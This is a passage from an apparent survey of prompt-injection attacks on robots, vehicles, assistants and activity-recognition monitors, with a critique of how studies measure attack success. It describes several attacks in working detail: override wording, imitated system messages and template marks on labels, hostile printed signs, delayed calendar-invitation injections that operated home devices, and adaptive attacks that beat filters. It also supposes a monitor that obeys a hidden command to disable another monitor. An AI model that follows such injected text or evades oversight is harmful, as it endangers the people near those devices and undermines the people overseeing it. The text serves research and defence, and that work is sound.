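Text that arrives through a camera or a microphone first has to become words. If *v* is the image or sound, *r* the recognition software and *h* the translation module, the chain is:

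*t* = *r*(*v*), *y* = *f*(*s* ⊕ *t*), *u* = *h*(*y*)

Here *t* is the recognised text, *y* the model's answer and *u* the command sent to the device. An attacker who can only put up a sign or speak controls just *v*. For the attack to work, the recogniser must read the words correctly, the model must choose the attacker's action, and the translation module must convert that choice into a command. Vision-language models take the image directly and need no separate *r*, but they must still read the lettering.

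Many attacks that work on chatbots fail at the last step. According to Huang and colleagues, the plans these attacks produce often contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist, so the robot cannot run them. A fixed menu of actions limits what the attacker can choose, but it also removes this obstacle because the software can run any action the model picks from the menu. Huang and colleagues also describe models that refuse a request in words but still output the harmful commands. A translation module that reads only the commands would carry them out.

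### Two destinations on one label

Besides the false laser scans, Dorzhiev tested hostile text on a simulated robot. The robot's camera photographs a label on an object, character-recognition software extracts the text, and the language model outputs an action for one of two zones. Fixed code turns that output into a velocity command.

The harmless label sends the robot to zone A. Dorzhiev wrote three hostile versions meant to send it to zone B. One contains a plain order to disregard earlier instructions, another imitates a system message after a line break, and another imitates the marks that enclose an instruction in some models' templates. He ran each version 100 times on each of five models, with these success rates:

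| Model | Parameters | Plain override | Imitated system message | Imitated template marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B never followed the plain override but always followed the two imitations. Dorzhiev suspects that their training targeted the usual wording of an override, though he did not test this. The pattern fits Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks.

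The table doesn't show whether larger models are safer. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than the 7B and 8B models, but so did the smallest model. There is only one model of each size, and differences in developer, training and, in DeepSeek's case, hosting service could also explain the results. Dorzhiev therefore claims only that size alone does not make a model resistant, and one large model that fails is enough to establish that. Testing whether size helps or hurts would require comparing several sizes from one family, trained in the same way.

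These rates are also weaker evidence of disobedience than they appear, because the robot took its legitimate command from the same label that the attacker altered, and the model had no separate instruction to go to zone A. A person given a label with two destinations might also go to the second. Since this attacker can replace labels, a label that named only zone B would presumably have worked too.

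As with the false scans, the runs in each cell only repeat a single text. Even so, the number of runs mattered for DeepSeek, which seemed to follow the imitated template marks every time in five runs but did so in only 61% of 100 runs. Fifteen of the 100 timed out, and Dorzhiev counted them as failed attacks. Among the 85 that finished, the rate was 72%.

For the visual test, Dorzhiev drew the texts as five small image files, one of them blurred. The recognition software read all five, and his filter passed the harmless one and blocked the four hostile ones. The test confirms that software can read such text from an image, but it does not show how often the robot obeyed.

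The audio test gives success rates, but only for DeepSeek. Dorzhiev synthesised speech from the texts, and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed each recording once. DeepSeek then received each transcript 30 times. The plain override and the imitated system message succeeded in all 30 runs, and the imitated template marks succeeded in 29, with one timeout. The last result is surprising because Whisper had turned the marks into ordinary words, and the transcript's word error rate was 91.7%. DeepSeek had followed the intact version less often. Perhaps the marks had hindered the attack, and the model was responding to the command between them. The recordings went straight to the recogniser, so the test leaves out the effects of distance, echo and the noise of a working robot.

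The filter failed in 10.2% of the trials with disguised instructions. One especially effective but crude rule blocked any text that named both zones, so it would also have blocked a genuine correction from the operator that mentioned both. Dorzhiev checked for false alarms with 20 harmless commands, but these could not reveal the problem because each named only one zone.

### A notice in the kitchen

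Unlike Dorzhiev's label test, *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) included a condition in which the assigned task stays intact and the hostile text arrives from somewhere else. (Nagaraja and Bahsi also worked on the threat model of the cloud-planned robot described earlier.) The study consisted of 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini controlling up to three robots. In the main single-robot test, the task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge.

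The attacker either altered this task instruction or placed text in the surroundings, as if on a notice. One harmful goal was to break a mug and an egg. The other took four dependent steps and ended with a knife inside a closed microwave. Each figure below is the average share of harmful steps that the robot completed over five runs:

| Goal | Style of the text | In the surroundings | In the task instruction |
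|---|---|---|---|
| Break two objects | Bare order | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Break two objects | Claimed authority | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Break two objects | False hazard notice | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Break two objects | Software-style commands | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Knife in microwave | Claimed authority | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Knife in microwave | False hazard notice | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Knife in microwave | Software-style commands | 0.05 | 0.60 |

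A bare order worked better in the task instruction than on a notice, so the model treated the two somewhat differently. This difference largely disappeared when the text claimed authority, reported a hazard or imitated software commands. Each cell covers two objects and five runs, so a gap of 0.10 is one broken object. Gaps that small are weak evidence, but the larger ones for the four-step goal are more convincing.

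Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the system's design. Three modules, including the planner, receive the task instruction, but only the module that chooses the next action receives the notice. In a later experiment, however, their planner turned a notice seen by one robot into harmful subtasks in three of five runs. The notice evidently can reach the planner, so the explanation is incomplete.

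Another text falsely reported a fault in the fridge and named a different place for the food. In nine of ten runs, the robot achieved neither the attacker's goal nor its own. This attack on availability needs no harmful action from the menu. Some failures would have happened anyway, since the robot finished its task in only seven of ten runs without an attack.

Nagaraja and colleagues classify 44 of the 80 runs in this first phase as "full hijack", meaning that the robot achieved the harmful goal and failed its task. The word "full" is too strong. In the microwave tests, they count the harmful goal as achieved in 19 of 30 runs (63%), but the robot completed only 30% of the harmful steps on average, so some of those 19 runs must have stopped partway.

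When several robots worked together, the model chose an action for each of them in a single call. A false hazard notice seen only by the first robot led the second to perform harmful actions in all five runs, and in three of five when the researchers repeated the test. A notice seen only by the second robot never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the model writes the first robot's action before it reads the second robot's notice. That explanation cannot be right as stated, because the model receives both robots' observations in one prompt before it writes anything. Order may matter for another reason, but their advice to put the least trusted input last needs a better test.

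Giving each robot its own call stopped the second robot's harmful actions in all five runs, but the robot that saw the notice still followed it. Another notice, written to get around this separation, presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food. In one of five runs, it led the second robot to act through the memory that the robots shared. In 13 of the 30 runs in the first set of tests with several robots, the team finished its task and also carried out at least part of the harmful goal. A monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the harmful actions in all 13.

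The simulated robots could not read a notice. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text directly into the list of observations. They call their rates an upper bound because real recognition software would misread some notices. The bound accounts only for recognition errors, so better wording or another model could still produce higher rates.

### Paper notes and printed signs

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on the table. Three vision-language models had to choose an item and a basket. The researchers combined 20 hostile notes and one harmless control note with three layouts and three wordings of the operator's command. They ran each combination ten times with each model, for a total of 5,670 trials.

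GPT-4o chose the attacker's outcome in 27.0% of attack trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. Gemini's rate was higher when the command was more detailed. It was 21.3% when the command named only a fruit and the blue basket, and 41.2% when the command gave the sorting rule for every kind of item. A note may be more effective when it can amend a stated rule, but the commands also differed in other ways.

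In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had detected the text. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. A warning to disregard text in the scene was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification stage was 85–100% effective. Masking all text before the model received the image stopped every attack, but a robot with that defence could not sort parcels by their labels. In all of these trials, the models only planned actions for still photographs, and no robot arm moved.

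Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put printed signs in front of a real robotic car. Instead of writing notes by hand, they searched for signs that work. The attacker has a set of photographs *I*ᵢ and wants the model to give the answer *y*ᵢ for each. A function *g* adds a sign to the photograph, with its wording and colours specified by *π*. The best sign gives the wanted answer for as many photographs as possible:

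max over *π* of Σᵢ 𝟙[*f*(*p*, *g*(*I*ᵢ; *π*)) = *y*ᵢ]

The symbol 𝟙 equals one when the answers match and zero otherwise, and *p* is the text prompt. A second language model generates phrases and revises them based on the target's answers. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the best ones and samples more like them. The attacker needs no access to the target's weights but knows the prompt and can query the target beforehand.

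On the car, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The figures give the share of camera images for which the model told the car to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

Burbano and colleagues describe a successful attack as one in which the car moves forward and collides, but they calculated the rates from the model's answers to photographs and report no count of collisions. For comparison, they removed the sign entirely, whereas Samarakoon and colleagues used a harmless note to control for the mere presence of text. A harmless sign would probably not have raised GPT-4o's rate from 4% to about 90%, but the missing control matters more for InternVL.

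In its explanation for one image, GPT-4o mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but interpreted the sign as suggesting that it was safe to proceed. In a flight simulation, a drone went to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign described that roof as safe, but always chose the safer roof when there was no sign. The drone's sign is a false claim rather than a command in the narrow sense, but it leads to an action just as directly. Road vehicles cannot avoid the problem by ignoring all text, because they have to obey genuine signs and people who direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation.

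### An invitation that opened a window

Hostile text did move physical devices in a demonstration by Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, and they needed neither a sign nor a false sensor reading. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations, using their own accounts and premises. The assistant has a central language model that passes requests to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for household devices. The attack ran as follows:

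1. The attacker sent an invitation with an instruction in its title.
2. The user asked Gemini about coming events, and the calendar agent returned the title to the central model.
3. The instruction told the model to wait for an ordinary reply, such as thanks.
4. When the user gave that reply, the central model called the home agent, which opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights.

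Google had designed the system so that one agent could not start another and each agent's context stayed private. The attack got around these restrictions because every agent's output goes to the central model, which is allowed to start the others. The delay moved the harmful action to a later turn, when the user was no longer asking about the calendar.

An attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept invitations from the attacker. Nassi and colleagues recorded videos of their attacks but report no success rates, so their demonstration shows that the route worked but not how reliably. The invitation corresponds to the wrist monitor's care note, not to its accelerometer readings.

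Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a June statement, the company said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* also lists security reminders to the model and notifications to users.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that defences could lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium, and of the boiler and light attacks from high to low. They based this on assumed scores for the skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, rather than on repeating the attacks. The defences they assumed, such as comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside data, differ from those Google announced.

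Calendar invitations could still carry injected instructions after these changes. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes a flaw, found by the security company Miggo, that let text in an invitation's description expose private meeting data. The flaw involved no household devices and has since been mitigated. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026), Gavish wrote for Google's security team that injection is not a problem one "solves". He reports that further training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no figures.

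Gavish also describes fixed policies on which tools the assistant may use one after another. For example, the wrist monitor could require the carer to confirm any change the model tries to make to the alarm settings after reading a care note. This rule would apply even if the model did not recognise the attack, but the carer might approve a change that the model justifies with the same false note.

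Newer models are not reliably better at ignoring text in an image. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, compared 12 vision-language models, with GPT-5.2 judging the answers. Larger models generally followed the hostile text more often, and Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and the largest Qwen3-VL model were the most susceptible. The attacks worked best when the model had to make an explicit judgement or give guidance, and when the text suited the scene. The comparisons used digital images and measured the models' answers. An assistant that asks for confirmation could still stop the resulting action, but once smart glasses tell their wearer to cross the road, software can no longer intervene.

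## How studies decide that an attack succeeded

As described earlier, Wang and colleagues state one criterion of success, a match with the injected objective, but count another, correct answers that become wrong. To compare the two, let *y* be the model's answer to the genuine prompt, *y*ᵃᵈᵛ its answer under attack, *y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ what the wearer was really doing and *y*\* the answer the attacker wants. An experimenter can then choose among three conditions:

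- Targeted success: *y*ᵃᵈᵛ = *y*\*
- Untargeted success: *y*ᵃᵈᵛ ≠ *y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ
- Deviation: *y*ᵃᵈᵛ ≠ *y*

The stated criterion is targeted success. The published ASR is untargeted success among the readings that the model had classified correctly:

ASR = (number with *y* = *y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ and *y*ᵃᵈᵛ ≠ *y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ) / (number with *y* = *y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ)

Wang and colleagues define the rate only in words, and this denominator is the most natural reading of their definition. The systems they attacked produce different kinds of output, so a second language model converted each output into an activity label before scoring. If a system wrote a poem, the score depended on the label the second model gave the poem.

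### One attack, several success rates

Suppose the wrist monitor classifies 100 four-second windows, none of which shows walking, and gets 90 right without an attack. An attacker who wants the answer "walk" then adds a sentence to the care note. Of the 90 windows that were classified correctly before, 30 now come out as "walk", 20 get some other wrong label and 40 stay correct. The untargeted success rate, which counts any wrong label, is 50/90, or 55.6%. The targeted rate, which counts only "walk", is 30/90, or 33.3%. Mistaking the untargeted rate for the targeted one would overstate the attacker's success at producing "walk" by two-thirds.

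The other ten windows matter if the experimenter scores all 100. Say that the model called four of them "walk" before the attack and still does, keeps its wrong answer on three more, and happens to get the last three right. The same attack now has six success rates:

| What the experimenter counts | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that became wrong | 50 | 90 | 55.6% |
| Correct answers that became "walk" | 30 | 90 | 33.3% |
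| All wrong answers | 57 | 100 | 57% |
| All changed answers | 53 | 100 | 53% |
| All "walk" answers | 34 | 100 | 34% |
| "Walk" answers beyond those without an attack | 30 | 100 | 30% |

Deviation counts the three accidental corrections as successes, because those answers changed too. It is still useful when nobody knows the true activity, as with recordings from someone's home.

Four of the 34 "walk" answers owe nothing to the attacker, so the experimenter has to subtract them:

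Net targeted effect = P(*y*ᵃᵈᵛ = *y*\*) − P(*y* = *y*\*)

The model might label some of the 90 windows "walk" even without the hostile wording, although it had classified all of them correctly and none was "walk". The experimenter selected those windows for their correct answers in one run, and a model that varies from run to run may get some of them wrong in the next. Any extra text in the prompt may also affect the model's answers. If a harmless sentence of the same length produced "walk" in nine of the 90 windows, the hostile wording would account for only 23.3 of the 33.3 percentage points.

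Comparing an attack's errors with chance helps show whether it steers the model toward a target label or only confuses it. Suppose an attack aimed at "walk" causes 50 errors, and the model answers "walk" in 30 of them. With five labels, each window has four possible wrong answers, so random errors would produce "walk" about 12 times, and 30 is good evidence of steering. An untargeted success rate alone doesn't allow this check, because it doesn't show which wrong labels the model gave.

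### Whether the model did the attacker's task

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* proposes two measures that look for the injected task itself. The attack success value (ASV) compares the answer under attack with *y*ᵉ, the correct answer to the injected task. The matching rate (MR) compares it with what the model answers when it receives the injected task alone. In the notation used earlier for the two tasks, both are averages over pairs of target and injected data:

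ASV = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)), *y*ᵉ]

MR = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)), *f*(*s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ)]

For classification tasks, *M* is 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise. For summaries and grammar corrections, *M* is a graded similarity score.

The MR is needed alongside the ASV because a model can obey the attacker but do the injected task badly. If a model classifies spam correctly 60% of the time and always switches to the injected spam task, the ASV is 60% although the attack never failed, while the MR is 100%. When the injected task is only to print "sit", the two measures are the same. Over ten models and 49 combinations of tasks, the benchmark's strongest attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and an average MR of 0.78. The ASV rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation for the MR was 0.64, so the ASV probably didn't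 rise just because larger models do the injected task better.

A match is weak evidence of a successful attack if the target task would have produced the same answer anyway. So when both tasks were of the same type, the experimenters chose target and injected data with different true labels. The formula can still count an ordinary mistake as a successful attack, though this is a smaller problem. For example, if the target message is spam and the injected one is not, a model that misclassifies the target message without being influenced by the injection also answers "non-spam". The benchmark also reports accuracy without an attack, so readers can estimate how large this effect could be.

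### Success in an agent's run

An agent takes many steps, so it can complete the user's task and also carry out the attacker's goal in the same run. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark of software agents in simulated banking, office, travel and messaging tasks, uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes correctly, with no adversarial side effects, when an injection is present. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

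*AgentDojo* sometimes subtracts utility under attack from 100% and reports the result as an untargeted success rate. UK Government BEIS's guide to running the benchmark, also titled *AgentDojo*, treats utility under attack as a measure of robustness to denial of service. The untargeted rate can mislead when an agent performs poorly even without an attack. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives Llama 3.1 8B a utility under attack of 24.85% on the easiest tasks, which would make the untargeted rate about 75%, but the attacker's goal was met in only 4.24% of cases. Much of the 75% may come from the model's own inability, and determining how much would require its benign utility.

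Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, add a joint success rate, the share of runs in which both the user's task and the attacker's goal are completed. They tested static injections and injections that another model had refined using feedback on earlier failures. Their three rates are enough to work out all four outcomes, here for DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 510 cases:

| Completed | Static injections | Refined injections |
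|---|---|---|
| Both goals | 21.0% | 28.8% |
| Attacker's goal only | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| User's task only | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| Neither | 16.7% | 5.7% |

The targeted rate rose from 32.9% with the static attack to 47.8% with the refined one. Chen and colleagues define utility under attack as completion of the user's task despite the injection, and under that definition the untargeted rate fell from 28.6% to 24.7%. The original definition also disqualifies runs with side effects, and under it the untargeted rate rose from 49.6% to 53.5%. Whether the refined attack looks weaker or stronger on this measure therefore depends on a condition that was left unstated. For example, a monitor that raises the alarm and then obeys a hidden command to disable the next one has completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the run counts as useful under the first definition but not the second.

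Studies also differ in how much of the harmful action they require. In *IterInject* the attacker wants a target action *a* to occur at any of the run's *T* steps:

*a* ∈ {*a*₁, …, *a*_T}

An agent that switches the alerts off at its second step and back on at its fifth meets this condition, though a check of the final settings would miss it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) judges success from both the final state and the record of tool calls, using the same procedure for 13 models and two places of attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates strict success, in which the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments, from relaxed success, which also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. The attack would count only as a relaxed success if the agent followed the attacker and tried to disable the alerts but named the wrong device,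 which would leave the carer safe this time.

A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent did nothing. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default system prompt. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete, whether or not it had recognised an attack. The experimenters changed the system prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act. For their refinement process, Chen and colleagues distinguish complete success, partial success, detection and an ignored injection, which gives a designer much more information than recording only that an attack failed.

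### Wrong answers that look like the assigned task

An attacker gains little by making a fall detector print "HACKED". Making it report "sit" is more useful because that is a valid answer and looks like normal output. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack near-target prompt injection, which seeks a response that resembles the legitimate answer but contains an incorrect or harmful change. They tested whether resistance to conspicuous attacks carries over to near-target ones.

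Their example is a workshop announcement. The planning notes give the starting time as 10 a.m., and the injected instruction asks for an announcement that gives 11 a.m. In formal terms, they take a legitimate answer *y*_ref, a measure *d* of how much two answers differ, and the set *D* of incorrect or harmful answers:

Near targets = {*y* : *d*(*y*, *y*_ref) ≤ *ε*} ∩ *D*

The limit *ε* is only conceptual, because the study enforced no numerical distance. It asked a language model to generate the targets and matching instructions while keeping most of the legitimate answer. On the wrist monitor, if *y*_ref is "fall", each of the other four labels is a plausible near target.

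After further checks, Gong and colleagues removed targets that were only another way of giving a correct answer. They then inserted each instruction into the outside data without deleting anything. They counted an attack as successful if the model made the specified change when attacked but not in a run without the attack. This applies the subtraction described above to each case. Incorrect and harmful targets had separate tracks. As a baseline, they used instructions unrelated to the user's task, such as advertising a product, from existing benchmarks.

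For language tasks from ten datasets, these are the shares of samples on which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Fixed, unrelated target | Near target, incorrect | Near target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
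| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Meta-SecAlign was trained to resist prompt injection, yet its attack success rate rose more than tenfold for incorrect targets. For every model, one attempt at an incorrect target succeeded more often than three attempts at unrelated ones. The pattern also held for agents, where attacks with incorrect targets succeeded on 7.5–32.4% of samples in *AgentDojo* and 16.5–43.4% in a second benchmark.

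Chance can explain only a little of this. A model will hardly ever advertise an unknown brand by accident, but it may give an incomplete answer without any attack, and one clean run does not catch every such mistake. If a model had a 2% chance of making each specified error without an attack, three attempts would still record a success on about 5.8% of samples, which is far below most of the incorrect-target rates.

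The scoring needs more caution. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a panel of three experts on 91–93% of 300 audited records, which Gong and colleagues describe as randomly sampled. But the reported agreement and F1 score for unrelated targets imply that the judge and panel agreed on 23 successes in 100 records, while single attempts at such targets succeeded about 1% of the time on average. The audited records evidently contained far more successes than the experiment as a whole, so the judge's accuracy on them may not hold for the rest of the experiment.

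The comparison for agents also uses two different checks for success. A near-target attack counted as a success if the agent called the right tool with the right key arguments, while an unrelated attack had to pass the benchmark's own check of the resulting state. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that nearness makes a given goal easier to achieve. The attacks also differed in wording and consequences. One banking attack classed as harmful raised a payment from 50 to 51, while the unrelated attack on the same task changed the user's password.

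Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on conspicuous goals when testing a sensing system. A designer could see a thousand injections that request poems and slogans fail, yet know very little about whether a care note can change the system's output from "fall" to "sit".

### When drift has no single target

Hedged wording changes a model's answer without specifying a new one. An attacker who only wants to hide falls has no single target answer *y*\*, so success is better defined by a set of acceptable answers. The attack succeeds if the true activity *y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ is "fall" and the model's answer under attack, *y*ᵃᵈᵛ, is in {walk, run, sit, stand}.

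Even this test misses drift that has not yet changed a label. Wang and colleagues describe drift as a shift in the model's decision boundary, which an experimenter could measure directly by describing impacts of increasing size and finding the peak acceleration at which the model answers "fall" half the time. Suppose this is 2.2 g with plain wording and 3.6 g with hedged wording. The man's 3.4 g fall would then go unreported, while a harder one would still raise the alarm. An attack that moved the boundary only to 3 g would score zero on this fall, but it would hide falls between 2.2 g and 3 g.

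When an attack relies on contaminated context, a study also has to measure whether the system retrieves the poisoned text. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) treats retrieval as a separate condition for success. If a test gives the poisoned text directly to the model, the success rate it reports is an upper limit that assumes retrieval never fails.

*AegisAgent* is little help with drift because it reports success rates only as averages over all attacks. For individual attacks, including hedging, it gives a harm score, which does not measure how often the answer changed.

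### Weighting errors by harm

Wang and colleagues compute that score by giving each prediction a hazard level from 1 to 5, based on how dangerous it is to mistake the true activity for the predicted one, and averaging the levels. This is sensible because mistaking sitting for standing matters less than mistaking a fall for sitting. But an average can hide how often an attack works. In the worked example, suppose each of the 50 new errors has level 4 and each of the 40 correct answers has level 1. The average is 4.0 over the errors and about 2.7 over all 90 windows. The definition allows both calculations, since it refers to erroneous predictions in one sentence and to every prediction in another. If only errors are counted, an attack that caused a single level-5 error and otherwise failed would get the worst possible score.

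It is clearer to give correct answers no weight and average over everything. If *w* is the cost of mistaking one activity for another:

Harm per window = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*y*ᵗʳᵘᵉ, *y*ᵃᵈᵛ)

If a missed fall is given a harm score of 100 and a false alarm a score of 5, an attack that hides two falls does more harm (200) than one that raises thirty false alarms (150). A study should report these scores because they are judgements about the man's care, and a carer may set them differently from an engineer. For a factory pump, the equivalent test might be whether the attack changes the urgency of the system's repair requests.

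Rare events need a separate success rate. If ten of 10,000 windows show a fall and an attack makes the model label all ten as "sit", the model's overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, although the attack's success rate among falls is 100%.

### How many trials are enough

Dorzhiev gives a good warning about small samples. DeepSeek had followed the imitated template marks in all of his first five runs but in only 61 of 100. If 61% was the true rate, five successes in a row would still happen about once in twelve tries. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

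*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 61 successes in 100 runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 51–71%. The approximation breaks down when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, but an exact calculation still works and gives 48–100% for five successes in five runs. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs as a practical baseline, with intervals reported. His filter raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

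*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* follows the better practice of reporting intervals for most of its success rates. Extra training lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 4.24% (2.42–6.67%) to 0.91% (0.30–2.42%). For a further version, the paper reports 0.00% without an interval. All the percentages are consistent with a total of 330 cases, and with zero successes in 330, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%.

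Repeating one text many times shows how variable the model is on that text, but not how it would handle another. If all 570 trials of Dorzhiev's filter with disguised instructions were independent, the confidence interval for its 10.2% failure rate would be about 8–13%. But two of the 19 instructions caused all the failures. Counting instructions rather than trials gives an interval of roughly 1–33%, which is a better guide to how the filter would handle a new disguise, though it still assumes that the 19 were a fair sample. The same argument applies to wearers in activity recognition, where a thousand windows from one man are still a sample of one person.

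Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and reported averages without intervals. Repetition reduces the noise from the model's own variation, but it would not show how much the result depended on the choice of readings or wording. Intervals also help readers avoid ranking models on tiny differences. Gong and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as the most resistant to harmful targets, at 4.1% against 4.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a difference of about three samples in 1,399.

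### Attackers who try again

A fixed list of attacks shows how a system handles that list. *AgentDojo* sometimes counts a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds, to represent an attacker who picks the best one for each task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of *N* separate attempts to optimise and run an attack succeeds. If each attempt had an independent chance *q*, the result would be

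Success@N = 1 − (1 − *q*)^N

Real attempts are rarely independent. On GPT-5.6 Sol, single attempts at incorrect near targets succeeded 15.9% of the time. The formula for independent attempts predicts that at least one of three would succeed 40.5% of the time, but Gong and colleagues measured 33.0%, presumably because the attempts tended to succeed on the same vulnerable samples. A success rate for three attempts therefore cannot be used in place of a rate for one, or the reverse.

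The success rate that matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm can keep trying. An hour contains 900 four-second windows, so if each has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in that hour is about 59%. Hiding a fall allows only one attempt, unless the attacker can practise on an identical monitor beforehand.

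Retrying with a better attack is more dangerous than retrying with the same one. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter called PIGuard, and the standard attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases. Attacks adapted to the system succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking, more than the standard attack had achieved without the filter. Anyone who saw only the 0.0% would have thought the filter was a complete defence. They also would not have known that it lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

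The user's task also affects the attack success rate. In the banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AutoDojo* reached 66.7% on tasks that left the choice of action most open and 13.9% on fully specified ones. The wrist monitor's narrow question is closer to a fully specified task, so a success rate measured on open-ended agents may overstate the monitor's risk.

### What a study should report for each goal

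Whatever the attacker wants, a study should print its success condition as a formula or an exact rule and give the counts behind every percentage. It should report accuracy without an attack, the number of different readings, people and attack texts, and an interval that respects those numbers. It also has to say how many attempts the attacker had, whether he adapted to the defence, and how often timeouts or unreadable answers occurred. If a language model did the scoring, people should check a sample drawn from the actual results. Each goal then needs its own minimum:

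| Attacker's goal | Success to count | Comparison to make | Figures to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong interpretation | The chosen label and, separately, any wrong label, for each true activity | The same readings unaltered, and with random noise of equal strength | Size of the change to the signal, and the description it produced |
| Task redirection | Completion of the injected task, including targets that are valid answers | The injected task alone, and harmless text of the same length | Whether the model also completed its assigned task |
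| Drifted meaning or contaminated context | An answer in a set named in advance, or a measured shift in the boundary between labels | An accurate paraphrase, or a true note of the same length | Rates of storage, retrieval and use, and how long the effect lasted |
| Injected command | The named action, carried out with the right arguments | The same run without hostile text | Attempts, partial actions, actions stopped by a person or a rule, and the final state of the device |

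## Fifteen attacks on five activity-recognition systems

The most direct evidence about attacks on LLM-based activity recognition comes from one experiment by Wang and colleagues. They ran the fifteen attacks in their catalogue against HARGPT, LLaSA, ContextGPT, MotionGPT and IMUGPT 2.0, using three public datasets:

- USC-HAD covers 12 daily activities, recorded with accelerometers and gyroscopes worn on the body.
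- UCI HAR covers six activities, recorded with a smartphone.
- PAMAP2 covers 18 activities, recorded with IMUs at several places on the body.

The researchers repeated each experiment five times and reported averages. They used four language models (GPT-4o, Gemini, LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek-V3) to turn the systems' varied outputs into activity labels for scoring. These models are old by 2026 standards. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024. The researchers do not specify the version of Gemini in the evaluation.

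If the researchers tried every attack with every system, dataset and labelling model, they tested 15 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 900 combinations. They published only 20 pairs of attack success rates and 15 harm scores, all averages, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether one dataset accounts for most of the damage. They also don't report the number of people or sensor windows in the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues write that they trained the five systems on the datasets, but they also describe HARGPT as working without training. In the evaluation, they do not explain how IMU recordings became the three-dimensional body motion that MotionGPT needs. None of the MotionGPT prompts in the appendix is a request for an activity label, and one is a request for a waltz. The reference list credits HARGPT to five people who did not write it. These problems add to the earlier doubt about whether the tested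 prompts represent the published systems.

### The reported damage

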